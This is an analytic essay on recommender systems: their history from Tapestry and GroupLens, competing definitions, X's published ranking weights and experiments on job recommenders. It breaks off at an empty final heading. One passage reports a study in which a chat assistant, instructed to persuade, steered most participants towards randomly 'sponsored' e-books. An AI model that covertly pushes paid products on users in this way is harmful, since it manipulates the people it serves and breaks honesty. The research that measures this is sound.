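# Whether Recommender Systems Shape the Goals and Preferences They Are Built to Serve

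## How recommender systems grew out of information overload

A recommender system is software that selects or orders items for a person, using data about that person, other people or the items. Online shops use recommender systems to suggest products, streaming services use them to arrange films and songs, and social media companies use them to decide which posts come first. Researchers built the early ones between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s for people who had more mail, news or books than they could read. Those researchers mostly assumed that readers' tastes were already formed and that the software only had to find and serve those tastes. Critics have since argued that the software also changes people's tastes, and perhaps their goals.

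Someone might open a video app to learn to cook. She searches for a lesson on chopping onions and watches it. The app shows a clip from a cooking contest beside the lesson, and she taps it, and then the next one. After two hours, she has become a fan of cooking contests but hasn't cooked anything.

In ordinary talk, "what users want" can mean any of several things in this story. Each tap was a *choice*, which is what a person clicks, watches, buys or follows on a given occasion. Her new fondness for contests, if it lasts, is a *preference*, a lasting disposition to favour some things over others. Learning to cook was her *goal*, the thing she was trying to achieve. A goal can conflict with what a person wants in the moment, as hers did by about the second clip. The company behind the app observes only *engagement*, which is measured use such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and return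 visits. An analyst who concludes from the two hours that she likes contests has inferred a *revealed preference*, which is a preference based on what a person does. If the app had asked her at the start what she liked to watch, she might well have said lessons, and that answer would have been a *stated preference*.

The app affected her choices, since she could hardly have tapped a clip that never appeared. It may also have changed her preferences, or the clips may only have brought out a dormant taste for contests. Perhaps she gave up her goal, or perhaps she put it off until tomorrow and will resent the lost evening. Her watch time would be the same in all of these cases, which is a large part of why it is hard to tell what the app changed.

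### Filters that readers wrote

Early recommender systems were a response to electronic junk mail. In 1982 Peter Denning, then president of the Association for Computing Machinery, complained about it and called for software to sort and filter mail, as Jannach, Resnick and colleagues recount in *Recommender Systems* (2016). They trace the idea of filtering to 1960s proposals for "selective dissemination of information", in which a computer would compare new documents with a reader's interests. Early systems of this kind ranked documents by keywords that the reader supplied.

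*The information lens* (Malone, Grant and Turbak, 1986) described a more elaborate remedy, a system of the same name that gave people templates for their messages. A meeting notice, for example, could carry its date and place in separate fields, so that a simple rule could act on them without the computer having to understand English. *Intelligent information-sharing systems*, the 1987 article on the same prototype, presented it as an aid to groups as well as individuals. Users mostly wrote the rules by hand, according to Jannach and colleagues, but the designers already imagined a version in which people could endorse others whose opinions they valued, and those endorsements would raise or lower the priority of messages.

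Tapestry, an experimental mail system at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, put other people's reactions to work. Goldberg, Nichols and colleagues (1992), in *Using Collaborative Filtering to Weave an Information Tapestry*, called the practice collaborative filtering: people help one another to filter by recording how they reacted to what they read. Their example is a reader who wants the interesting articles from a busy discussion group for Unix experts. She has no time to read the whole group, and she cannot write a search expression that captures "interesting". She does know that Smith, Jones and O'Brien read everything there and reply to the better articles. So she sets up a filter for "documents replied to by Smith, Jones, or O'Brien." In Tapestry's query language the version for a single colleague, Joe, looked like this:

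`EXISTS (m1: m1.sender = 'Joe' AND m1.in-reply-to = {m})`

The query selects every document *m* to which Joe sent a reply, *m1*. Joe may reply days after a document arrives, so the software had to run each query repeatedly over the whole store of past documents.

Readers developed such filters by trial and error. In a scenario that Goldberg and colleagues describe, a user interested in mail filtering searches for the word "filtering" and gets far too many results. She finds that the search works much better when limited to documents with at least three endorsements, and she installs the improved query as a permanent filter. Because she wrote and revised the query herself, Tapestry needed no model of her tastes, and she could change the filter when her goal changed.

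However, the designers expected most people to pick from ready-made queries and never use the query language, so probably only enthusiasts would have used its full power to state a goal. A filter that names Smith is also already a stand-in for the goal, since the reader is assuming that Smith's replies track what she needs to know. Still, she chose that stand-in herself and could see what it was.

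### Predicting one reader's rating from another's

A Tapestry user had to know in advance whose judgement to trust, which was feasible within one laboratory but impractical among the strangers on Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups. By early 1994 Usenet had more than 8,000 groups, and over 140,000 people had posted to it within two weeks. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) automated the search for trustworthy readers. After reading an article, a user rated it from 1 to 5. Servers compared each user's past ratings with everyone else's and used the closest matches to predict how much the user would like unread articles. Users did not need to know whose ratings produced the predictions, and raters could use pseudonyms.

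The method fills in the blanks in a table with a row for each person and a column for each item. In an invented example, Ann, Bo and Cy have all rated three films, but only Bo and Cy have rated a new one.

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Mean of A to C | New film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | ? |
| Bo | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cy | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The calculation begins with a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and +1 that measures how far two people's ratings rise and fall together on the films that both have rated. Bo marks more harshly than Ann, but his ratings move exactly in step with hers, so his correlation with her is +1. Cy's ratings run the opposite way, so his is −1. Next, each person's rating of the new film becomes a distance from that person's own mean: Bo's 3 is one above his mean, and Cy's 3 is one below his. The last step multiplies each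 distance by the matching correlation, adds the results, divides by the sum of the correlations with their signs ignored, and adds the outcome to Ann's mean:

3 + [(+1)(+1) + (−1)(−1)] / (1 + 1) = 3 + (1 + 1)/2 = 4

Bo and Cy gave the film the same mark, and both marks count in its favour. Bo usually agrees with Ann, and 3 is high for him. Cy usually disagrees with her, and 3 is low for him. A further rater whose correlation with Ann was 0 would have left the prediction where it was. (Real correlations are seldom so clean, and a perfect one based on three films should impress nobody.)

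The 4 predicts only how much Ann will like a film, not why she is watching films this evening or whether doing so is good for her. It also depends on her tastes staying the same between the old ratings and the new film. Resnick and colleagues made this assumption explicitly, expecting preferences for most kinds of articles to be "fairly stable over time". Their other main assumption was that people who agreed in the past will agree again. They knew of evidence against it from an earlier study, which had found very small correlations between five newswire readers. They replied that five people were too few to show much, and that two readers might agree about technical articles but disagree about jokes, which is why they kept a separate table of ratings for every discussion group.

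They also noticed that predictions would affect the data used to make later predictions. If the first few readers rate an article poorly, others who would have liked it may never open it, so the mistake goes uncorrected. If people read only what one prediction method recommends, their ratings make a biased test of any rival method. The team therefore asked participants in its next trial to rate every article in a fixed set. They also wondered whether readers who followed only like-minded raters would split the "global village" into small tribes. Some splitting seemed to them unavoidable and even desirable, given how much there was to read, but they were concerned about whether ideas would still pass between the groups.

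A year later, Shardanand and Maes (1995), in *Social Information Filtering*, presented Ringo, a system from the MIT Media Lab that recommended albums and artists based on similarities between users' interest profiles, and they tested four algorithms for doing so. Users rated artists and received recommendations by e-mail. A thesis on the system, *Social Information Filtering for Music Recommendation*, gives two reasons for relying on other listeners instead of the content of the items: a computer has to be able to parse the content, which was difficult for music in 1995, and a content-based filter has no built-in way to lead people to things they were not looking for. Tapestry helped readers with searches they could more or less describe, while Ringo could recommend music its users would not have known to ask for. This benefited users, but it also left more of the direction of their listening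 to the software.

### Tastes that the software inferred

Rich (1979), in *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, described Grundy, a program that acted as a librarian, inferring its users' tastes and suggesting novels. This was thirteen years before Tapestry, so the history of recommender systems is not quite a steady progression from filters that people wrote to tastes that machines inferred.

Grundy first asked new users to describe themselves in a few words. Certain words triggered stereotypes, Rich's term for clusters of traits that tend to go together. Each trait had a value, typically from −5 to +5, and a confidence rating from 0 to 1,000. The stereotype of a sports person, for instance, assigned a taste for thrills of 5 with confidence 700 and a taste for romance of −5 with confidence 500. When stereotypes conflicted on a numerical trait, the program averaged the values, weighted by confidence.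 It then picked one strong trait at random, gathered books that suited that trait, compared each with the whole profile and described the best match to the user.

In a sample session, a man named John Greene typed several words, including "jewish" and "eccentric". From "jewish" the program inferred liberal politics and an interest in religion, and it offered him a novel about a woman who nearly becomes a nun, which he declined. His answers to four short questions showed that the relationship of man to God did not interest him, and the program changed his profile. It later recommended Thomas Pynchon's *The Crying of Lot 49* based on "eccentric", and he thought the book sounded good.

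Rich gave two reasons for inferring what users are like instead of asking them. A full set of questions would take too long, and psychological experiments suggested that people are bad at reporting their own mental processes and describe themselves differently depending on the company they are in. Distrust of stated preferences is therefore about as old as recommender systems. Rich also separated a user's long-term characteristics from short-term knowledge such as "the goal now being pursued", and chose to model the long-term characteristics because so little work existed on them. That choice leaves out the user's current goal, which matters in her own opening example. Someone who asks a librarian for books on China may be a small child, a pupil with an essay to write, a prospective tourist or a scholar, and the right book depends on what the person wants it for.

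Twenty-three people tried Grundy. When the program used its profiles to suggest books, they judged 102 suggestions good and 39 bad, a success rate of 72 per cent. When it picked books at random, they judged 54 good and 60 bad, or 47 per cent. A "good" suggestion was one that the user said he might like after a short description, and nobody checked whether he went on to read or enjoy the book. Grundy also used the profile to choose which features of a book to mention, whereas for the random books it chose the features at random. Some of the gap may therefore reflect more appealing descriptions rather than better-chosen books. The experiment measured an effect on choices, or on intended choices, and provides little evidence about whether the program had found anyone's preferences.

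The main change after 1979 was the source of the inference. Rich had to write stereotypes by hand, with almost no data to base them on. GroupLens and Ringo instead used other users' recorded ratings, which could accumulate without anyone deciding in advance what a sports person likes to read.

### From ratings to behaviour

People must stop what they are doing to give ratings, but a system can record their behaviour without interrupting them. In Tapestry, readers could already choose to have their filters treat a reply as a sign of interest. The first GroupLens clients recorded how many seconds a user spent on each article, but the servers did not use this figure.

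*GroupLens* (Konstan, Miller and colleagues, 1997), published in the year the field took its present name, reported on a larger trial in which 250 volunteers submitted 47,569 ratings over seven weeks of public use. Personalised predictions matched users' own ratings better than simple averages did. In a group for recipes, the correlation between prediction and rating was 0.33, against 0.05 for the average of all users; in a group for jokes, where people agreed more, it was 0.62 against 0.49. The team also found that people who spent a long time on an article tended to rate it highly, so reading time could stand in for a rating, at least on average. In individual cases, a long stay may also mean that the article was confusing or that the reader had stepped away.

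Konstan and colleagues judged a domain's suitability for recommender systems by its "predictive utility", which they defined as how effectively predictions influence what people decide to consume. If readers ignored the predictions, predictive utility would be low however accurate the predictions were. The designers therefore intended to influence choice. They wanted to "provide advice rather than exercise censorship", so they displayed a score beside each article instead of only shortening the list. But one of the most popular additions in the jokes group was a key that let readers skip the list and jump straight to the unread article with the highest predicted score.

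Shops had further reasons to influence choices. *Recommender Systems in E-Commerce* (Schafer, Konstan and Riedl, 1999) describes three ways in which recommendations increase sales. They turn "browsers into buyers" by helping visitors find something they want to buy. They increase the size of an order by suggesting further products, for instance at the checkout. They also build loyalty, since a customer who has spent time teaching one site her tastes would have to start again with a competitor. Schafer, Konstan and Riedl plainly thought that customers benefited too, and often they must have. But they also observed that a personal list of suggestions may help a customer decide about an item she was unsure about, because the suggestion itself counts in the item's favour. In that case the recommendation influences her choice as well as reflecting her preferences.

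The same survey describes online shops partway through the move from ratings to behaviour. Amazon invited customers to rate books on a five-point scale from "hated it" to "loved it", but it also listed books that buyers of a given book had frequently purchased, which required no ratings. The music shop CDNOW automatically added each purchase to a list of albums the customer owned and at first counted it as a sign of liking. The customer could then mark an album as owned but disliked, so her stated preference overrode the one inferred from her purchase.

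Researchers soon paid little attention to the difference between what people said they liked and what their behaviour suggested. According to Jannach and colleagues, the standard formulation by the early 2000s was a table of users and items in which each cell held a person's preference, taken either from an explicit report or from clicking, buying or spending time on the item. The task was to predict the empty cells. In 2006 Netflix, then mainly a DVD rental company, offered a million dollars to the first team that could predict ratings 10 per cent more accurately than its own software. It supplied 100 million customer ratings. More than 5,000 teams registered, and one won the prize in 2009.

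The contest greatly improved the mathematics, but it tested algorithms on ratings that customers had already given, which Jannach and colleagues describe as predicting the past. People tend to try what they expect to like and to rate what they love or hate, so existing ratings are a poor guide to how they would rate everything else. A test on old ratings also cannot detect whether a recommendation changes anyone's taste, because nobody receives recommendations during the test. Companies meanwhile judged their live systems by figures such as sales, site activity, and whether customers came back or renewed their subscriptions. These measures of engagement and revenue became the usual *objective*, the quantity that a company builds or trains its system to increase.

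### A large system in outline

A large system today generally works in stages, because it cannot examine every item closely each time someone opens the app. It first gathers candidates. One common technique represents the user's profile and each video or post as a long list of numbers, then picks the items whose numbers are closest to the user's. For the woman with the onions, this might yield a few hundred videos, including knife lessons and contest clips, since both are about cooking and the same people tend to watch both.

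A second, larger model then predicts whether she would click on each candidate, how long she would watch it, and whether she would like it or reply. These models have grown very large, with up to 150 billion parameters at Meta, which is comparable to some large language models. X's model uses a transformer, the type of neural network those language models are built on. The system combines the predictions into a *ranking score* for each candidate, usually a weighted sum, with weights that reflect what the company wants more of. It puts the highest-scoring candidates at the top of the screen, often after an adjustment that keeps near-identical items from appearing together.

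The system logs what she does next, and the company uses the log to train the models further. This creates a *feedback loop*, in which recommendations affect behaviour and the behaviour trains the next recommendations. Her goal can enter the loop only through traces such as the words she typed in the search box. Jannach and colleagues note that shopping sites infer a visitor's short-term aims from recently viewed pages, and a video app can do something similar. But these traces quickly become outdated. After she watches three contest clips, her recent history suggests an interest in contests, and the app ranks the knife lessons lower. The company then adds her two hours of watching to the training data as evidence that the contest clip was a good recommendation beside a lesson on chopping onions. The next person who searches for such a lesson is then slightly more likely to see the clip.

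## What counts as a recommender system, from search to social feeds

The woman who wanted to chop onions found a lesson by searching the video app, which also showed her a contest clip she hadn't searched for. Most people would call only the clip a recommendation. Researchers and legislators have defined recommender systems in several ways, and the choice of definition affects any claim about influence, because a definition limited to unrequested suggestions covers far fewer systems than one that includes every ordered list.

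### Four definitions

The name dates from 1997, when Paul Resnick and Hal Varian introduced a journal's special section with a short article, *Recommender Systems*. In a typical system, they wrote, people supply recommendations, which the software then "aggregates and directs to appropriate recipients". They preferred the new name to "collaborative filtering" for two reasons. People who supply recommendations may not be collaborating with those who receive them, and may not even know them. A system may also suggest especially interesting items, as well as marking those that a reader should skip. (Some critics think the friendlier name hides how much these systems influence people.)

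Read strictly, this definition requires people who recommend things, so it excludes Grundy, whose stereotypes Rich wrote by hand. But Resnick and Varian interpreted recommending broadly. Among the systems they introduced, PHOAKS collected web addresses that people mentioned in Usenet articles, and Siteseer collected people's bookmarks. People usually bookmark pages for their own use, but the software turns those bookmarks into advice for strangers. By the same reasoning, the woman's two hours of contest clips were a recommendation, even though she probably didn't know she was making one.

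Burke (2002), in *Hybrid Recommender Systems*, noted that the term had since widened to cover any system that gives people individualised recommendations or has the effect of steering each person towards "interesting or useful objects" among many options. This definition does not require people to recommend anything, so it includes Grundy. It also includes any system that steers people in this way, whatever its designers intended, but excludes a bestseller list that is the same for everyone. Burke and Ramezani later called the definition expansive and admitted that it gives people who build such systems little guidance.

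Adomavicius and Tuzhilin (2005), in *Towards the Next Generation of Recommender Systems*, gave engineers something more precise by defining the task instead of the system. Let C be the set of all users and S the set of all items that the system could recommend. Let u(c, s) be the utility of item s to user c, a number that measures how useful the item is to that user. For every user c, the system should choose the item s′ with the highest utility:

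s′(c) = arg max u(c, s), taken over all items s in S

"Arg max" means the item that produces the maximum, not the maximum value itself. As with the table of film ratings, the system usually has only some of the values and must estimate the rest.

The formula's choice then depends on what u measures. Adomavicius and Tuzhilin say it is usually a rating but can be any function, including the seller's profit. Suppose the woman would rate the knife lesson 5 and the contest clip 3, but would watch the lesson for four minutes and the clip for eleven. The formula selects the lesson if u is her rating and the clip if u is minutes watched. Both systems maximise "utility", but only the first is based on her opinion of the videos. The formula also has no term for what she is trying to do this evening, although Adomavicius and Tuzhilin listed contextual information among the improvements the field needed.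 It doesn't allow for the possibility that watching the chosen item will change how she rates the next one.

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, defines recommender systems more broadly in most respects. Article 3(s), in the text published by the Council of the EU, defines a recommender system as a fully or partially automated system that an online platform uses to suggest specific information to users or to prioritise it. The definition covers information shown "as a result of a search" and any other way of determining the "relative order or prominence of information displayed". It does not require personalisation, so a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts first, appears to count, as does a marketplace's list of search results. The law firm Freshfields also reads the definition as broad in its guide *DSA decoded # 10* (2026), and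 lists personalised advertisements and suggested groups among the things recommender systems show people.

However, the legal definition covers only systems that an "online platform" uses. Article 3(i) defines a platform as a service that stores information at its users' request and disseminates it to the public. A film service that licenses its own catalogue does not obviously fit this definition, although its rows of suggested films are among the best-known recommendations. The Act separately defines online search engines as services that let people search, in principle, all websites.

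Both the onion lesson and the contest clip would therefore count under the Act if the app hosts videos that its users upload. Under Burke's definition, the clip counts if the app chose it for her in particular, and the lesson counts only if the app also personalised her search results.

### What a query adds

*Information filtering and information retrieval* (Belkin and Croft, 1992) compared searching a collection with filtering a stream, five years before the field got its name. Retrieval, the paper's term for searching, begins with someone who has a goal, such as a task at work, and doesn't know enough to achieve it. She writes a query, the software compares it with a fairly static collection of texts, and she judges the results and perhaps rewrites the query. Filtering begins with longer-lasting or recurring goals, which can be as loose as wanting entertainment. The software compares each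 new text with a profile of the person's interests, so she can be largely passive.

At this level of abstraction, Belkin and Croft found retrieval and filtering almost identical, since each compares a description of what somebody wants with descriptions of texts. But researchers treated every retrieval query as an imperfect expression of what the person needed, while they assumed that a filtering profile could be correct. This seems the wrong way round, because a profile has to represent a person's interests for months and a query has to do so for only a few minutes. Belkin and Croft also allowed for reading to change what people want. A searcher may revise her information need after seeing the results, and a user of a filtering system may revise her lasting interests. Their models therefore already included a form of the influence that critics would later object to, although Belkin and Croft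 did not present it as a problem.

The plainest difference between search and recommendation today is that a recommender can work without a query. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, point out that news services need this ability because people can't search for events they haven't heard of. But a query supplies information that a person's history may lack. *DiffusionGS* (2025), which describes a search system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, gives the example of a shopper whose history with electronics might lead the software to suggest headphones. That suggestion won't help her if she searches for "running shoes".

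Someone who types a query is stating a goal for the moment. The query is usually incomplete, since "running shoes" could mean shoes for a marathon or for her brother, but she can check the results against it. If she gets a page of headphones, she knows it's a mistake. A feed offers no such check, because the company has to guess her goal from what she did before. If she opened the app without a goal, the first few posts may give her one. When she watches them, the guess appears to have been right, whether the software found an existing interest or created a new one.

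Recommenders commonly work without a query, but some do ask people what they need. Burke's restaurant guide, Entree, could infer that somewhere "quiet with an ocean view" might suit a request for a romantic dinner. He contrasted such systems with those that learn from past ratings, using the example of a steak-eater who becomes a vegetarian. A system that relies on her ratings will keep suggesting steakhouses until enough new ratings outweigh the old ones, while a system that asks about tonight's dinner can adapt at once.

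### Where the two overlap

Search engines have also moved towards recommendation. Burke described their basic job as returning the items that match a query, ranked by how well they match. But he added that Google blurred the distinction between search and recommendation, because it also favoured pages that authoritative pages linked to. He also treated Google as a simple recommender whose only profile of the user was her query. *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, by Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, includes answers to queries among the items that a system can recommend.

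Personalised search uses a person's history to interpret her query or rank the results, so two people who type the same words can see different lists. Stray and colleagues note that search results still tend to be much less personalised than feeds. Autocomplete recommends queries while the person is still typing. If she types "onion" and accepts the suggestion "onion soup recipe", the log will record a goal that the system partly suggested.

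Chat assistants combine search and recommendation more thoroughly. A user can describe her goal at length, and the assistant selects a few products or sources in reply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that can carry out tasks, describes shopping assistants that help people work out what they need, compare alternatives and complete purchases. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, notes that most earlier studies used questions written by researchers and did not test consumer apps. It also reviews audits that examined the sources AI search tools cite, including whether AI wrote them. An assistant that cites three articles has selected them much as a news feed would, even though the user asked a question.

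A seller can steer the answer even when the user states a goal. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 frequent e-book readers each chose a book to receive. The researchers randomly labelled a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. On a search page that moved sponsored books towards the top, 22.4 per cent of participants chose one, barely more than the 20 per cent expected by chance. With a chat assistant that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, the figure was 26.8 per cent, but the difference from search was not statistically significant. When the researchers told the assistant to persuade people, 61.2 per cent chose a sponsored book. Adding a warning and a visible "Sponsored" label reduced this only to 55.5 per cent, a drop that may have been due to chance.

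The instruction to persuade thus mattered far more than the chat format. Participants could also trade their book for a dollar, and those who had used a persuasive assistant kept theirs about as often as the others. This suggests they valued the books they had been steered towards, although about 5 per cent of them switched to the dollar once the researchers explained the sponsorship. These results concern a single book choice and provide no evidence of a lasting change in taste.

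Recommendations from AI assistants can also reach shops as searches. In *Straight to the Product*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) linked people's conversations with five AI assistants to their browsing at twenty large online retailers. When an assistant named a specific product at a store, the person visited that product's page within a day in 2.07 per cent of cases, compared with 0.02 per cent in earlier weeks. Most visits to a store after a recommendation showed no trace of the assistant's link, and 54 per cent followed a web search. When people searched shortly before their first visit, they named the recommended product 28 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent in earlier weeks. The store would log such a query as if the shopper had thought of the product herself, even though an assistant may have suggested it minutes earlier.

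Iannelli and Ai work for Scrunch AI, a vendor in this market, and did not disclose the size of their panel. They also observed people instead of randomly varying the answers, so some shoppers may already have had a product in mind. Only 8 per cent of the matching products had come up earlier in the shopper's own messages, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The study also measured visits, not purchases. Even so, it gives good reason to doubt that people always form the goal behind a query without a recommender's help.

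### Goals and signals in seven domains

How well a system can serve a goal depends partly on how much of that goal shows up in its data. The distances in this table are rough judgements about typical cases.

| Domain | Goal the user usually brings | Signals the system observes | Distance between goal and signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Find a suitable product | Searches, page views, purchases, returns | Short for a planned purchase, longer for gifts and impulse buys |
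| Film and music | Relax, suit a mood, discover something | Plays, skips, time spent | Moderate: people often finish what they enjoy, but also leave music on in the background |
| News | Find out what has happened and why it matters | Clicks, reading time, shares | Long: a click says little about what the reader learned |
| Social feeds | Keep up with people, pass the time, or nothing definite | Watch time, likes, replies, follows | Long, and hard to judge when the goal is vague |
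| Advertising | Usually none, as the advertiser brings the goal | Clicks and later purchases | Very long: the signals mainly measure the advertiser's success |
| Jobs | Get a suitable job | Searches, clicks, applications | Long: hiring comes later, often outside the site |
| Dating | Find a partner or company | Profile views, likes, messages | Long: the important events happen offline |

A single app can fall under several rows. Stray and colleagues note that services which depend on advertising often use one recommender for content and another for advertisements, each with its own objective. In one session, a person may see posts selected to hold her attention and advertisements selected to make her buy something. Referring to both recommenders as "the algorithm" hides this difference. So would attributing a result to the whole app when the experiment changed only the posts.

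Milano and colleagues point out that a family may share a streaming account, so the system treats several people as one user. If a child starts watching cartoons on her father's account, a researcher might conclude that his taste has changed. On a dating platform, someone who finds a perfect match is likely to leave, so the user's success can look like a loss in the company's data. A music service has no comparable reason to avoid recommending a perfect song, because the listener will probably want another.

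Resnick and Varian noted in 1997 that domains differ in how many items there are, how long the items stay relevant and what a choice costs. These differences limit how far a finding generalises. Even a system's own training data may not carry over from one task to another. *Dear Algo* (2026), which describes a system for both search and recommendation, reports that combining the two does not automatically improve either, although both can use the same catalogue. Item codes tuned for one task can worsen performance on the other.

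Evidence about people needs at least as much care. Even if repeated plays make listeners like a song more, repeated listings may not make jobseekers want a particular job. A listener can judge a song in three minutes and easily skip it next time, but a jobseeker may need months in a job to find out whether it suits her. By then, the site that recommended it may have recorded nothing after her application.

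## Why these tools are said not to be value-neutral

A job site has to choose which vacancy to put at the top of the page. It might choose the one the jobseeker would enjoy most, the one she is most likely to get, or the one whose employer paid for the spot. Critics who say that recommender systems are not value-neutral make different claims, which need different evidence. Some mean only that somebody had to make this choice. Others mean that the order of the list affects which jobs she applies for, or that months of such lists will change the kind of work she wants.

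The *objective claim* is that choosing what a system should increase is a value judgement. Anyone who can see the formula can check this without an experiment, by asking whether a sensible person could have chosen another objective and whether the recommendations would change as a result.

The *steering claim* is that the order of items influences what people choose. To test it, a researcher has to show similar people the same items in different orders, ideally assigned at random, and compare what they pick. Reading the code is not enough, because people might ignore the ranking. The effect may be small. In the e-book experiments by Salvi and colleagues, moving sponsored books up a search page barely increased the share of people who chose one.

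The *shaping claim* is that exposure changes what people like or what they are trying to achieve. This is much harder to show, because a researcher needs to measure people's preferences or goals before and after exposure, preferably outside the app, and compare any changes with those in similar people who saw something else. The second measurement must come late enough to rule out a passing mood. Mathematical models can show how exposure might cause such a change, but they can't establish that it has happened.

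The objective claim can be true when the other two are false. A list that everyone scrolls past still has an objective.

### Two posts and a set of weights

In 2023 Twitter, now called X, published part of the code behind its main feed. *Engagement Weight Calculator* explains that the feed ranked posts by a weighted sum of fifteen predictions, such as how likely a user was to like or reply to a post. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives the revised weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet (passing the post on to one's own followers) and 13.5 for a reply.

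Suppose a user has a 20 per cent chance of liking post A and a 1 per cent chance of replying to it. For post B, both chances are 5 per cent. Ignoring the other actions, the scores are:

A: 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.235

B: 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 13.5 = 0.70

Post B ranks first. If a like and a reply each had a weight of 1, Post A would rank first, by 0.21 to 0.10. The predictions about the user are the same in both cases, so only the weights change the order. Post A is ahead by 15 percentage points on likes and Post B by 4 on replies, so B ranks first whenever a reply counts for more than 3.75 likes, and under the 2023 weights it counted for 27.

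The user's past behaviour can't show whether 27 is too many. The predictions already account for her habits of liking and replying, and a reply may be a friendly question or the start of a quarrel. Twitter's staff evidently changed their minds about how much a reply should count. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, quotes an early reading of the file by Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, in which a reply was worth 27 retweets, and the revised weights halved that figure.

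X released a much fuller version of its code in August 2026, including its weights for different signals, as Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. According to two published readings of the code, *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) and *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a like still has a weight of 0.5 and a reply now has a weight of 5. A now scores 0.15 and B scores 0.275, so B still wins, but by less. If the user and the post's author follow each other, X raises the reply weight to 20, and B wins by 1.025 to 0.30. Copying a post's link also has a weight of 20, and reporting a post has a weight of −234.

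According to both accounts, a comment in the code explains that the weights reflect how often people take an action as well as how much X values it. Few people copy links, so a small weight on copying would hardly affect the ranking. X therefore doesn't necessarily consider a reply ten times as good as a like. The weights also multiply predictions about one viewer, not counts of what other people have done, so some users were wrong to conclude, by dividing 234 by 0.5, that one report cancels 468 likes. But even after allowing for frequency, someone at X had to decide how much influence replies should have.

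Removing hand-engineered features from a model doesn't remove such decisions. *X just open sourced its algorithm* quotes the documentation for an earlier release, in May, which said that X had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature". Features are the inputs from which a model makes its predictions. A model can learn from data how likely a reply is, but the data don't specify how much a reply should matter. If a company let software adjust the weights to whatever brings people back most often, the company would still have decided that return visits are what matters.

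If the company let its users decide instead, it would still need a way to combine their preferences into one decision. Stray and colleagues discuss social choice theory, which studies this problem, and conclude that no value-neutral method exists. They note that people may misstate their preferences to get better recommendations for themselves, and that someone must also decide what the vote is about.

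The published weights thus support the objective claim about as well as any evidence could, but they are much less useful for predicting what a given user will see. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* points out that training data usually matter more than code, so two models with different algorithms but the same data tend to behave more alike than two with the same algorithm but different data. X also withheld the systems that use Grok, its language model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said he wanted the public to be able to answer the question "Is X fair?", as ETV Bharat reported in *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). To answer it, people would need records of who saw what and some agreement on what fairness is.

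### Jobs people like and jobs they can get

The right objective is easier to discuss for a job recommender than for a social feed, because jobseekers have a more definite goal. The French public employment service had one recommender that reflected jobseekers' stated preferences and another that predicted which vacancies would lead to a hire. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) asked in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* which objective served jobseekers better.

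They began with a mathematical model. A jobseeker comes across vacancies one at a time and decides whether to apply. Applying takes effort and rejection is unpleasant, so a job with poor odds has to be more attractive before it is worth a try. The job's *surplus*, Δ, is its usefulness to her minus the minimum that would justify applying at those odds. She applies if Δ, plus a random amount for personal taste that the designers cannot see, is above zero. The value to her of coming across the vacancy is then:

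value = p × σ × ln(1 + e^(Δ/σ))

Here p is her chance of being hired if she applies, and σ measures how much the random tastes vary. The part after p is her average gain if applying leads to a job, counting the gain as zero when she doesn't apply. An invented example with σ = 1 shows how the possible objectives differ.

| Vacancy | Chance of hire, p | Surplus, Δ | Chance that she applies | Value to her |
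|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream job | 10% | 2 | 88% | 0.21 |
| Decent job | 50% | 0.5 | 62% | 0.49 |
| Dull job | 90% | −2 | 12% | 0.11 |

A recommender that maximises applications ranks the dream job first, while one that maximises the chance of a hire, given an application, ranks the dull job first. Neither puts the decent job first, although it has the highest value to her. Her applications are an imperfect guide to that value because they show only that applying seemed worthwhile, not how much she stood to gain.

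The researchers then ran two randomised field experiments with the employment service. In the first, they compared the two existing recommenders with combinations of them, and jobseekers responded better to lists that accounted for both preferences and hiring prospects. In the second, they added a recommender based on predicted applications and another that approximated the ranking by value. Both did substantially better than the original pair, especially on clicks and applications.

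Bied and colleagues also used the results to estimate their model and to score every recommender by jobseekers' expected gains. The recommender designed to approximate the best ranking came very close to it, but beat the application-based recommender by only a small margin. Both new systems far outscored the old ones, so the choice of objective mattered, but here predicted behaviour was nearly as good a guide as estimated welfare. Critics of engagement-based ranking should take that result seriously, although applying for a job is a more deliberate act than tapping on a video.

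The experiments also support the steering claim, because people randomly assigned to different recommenders clicked and applied at different rates. The lists contained different vacancies, so this is evidence about selection as well as order. The experiments did not test the shaping claim, that the lists changed what work people wanted.

The welfare gains are also estimates from a model, not measurements of wages or satisfaction, and the researchers did not set out to measure how using the systems at scale would affect employment. The model assumes that a jobseeker knows her chance of being hired when she decides whether to apply. If she is overconfident, the model will overestimate how much long shots benefit her. The welfare measure is also a value judgement, because it counts only the jobseeker's gains. A ministry that wanted to cut spending on benefits might reasonably prefer a ranking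 that favoured the dull job.

### What a ranking leaves out

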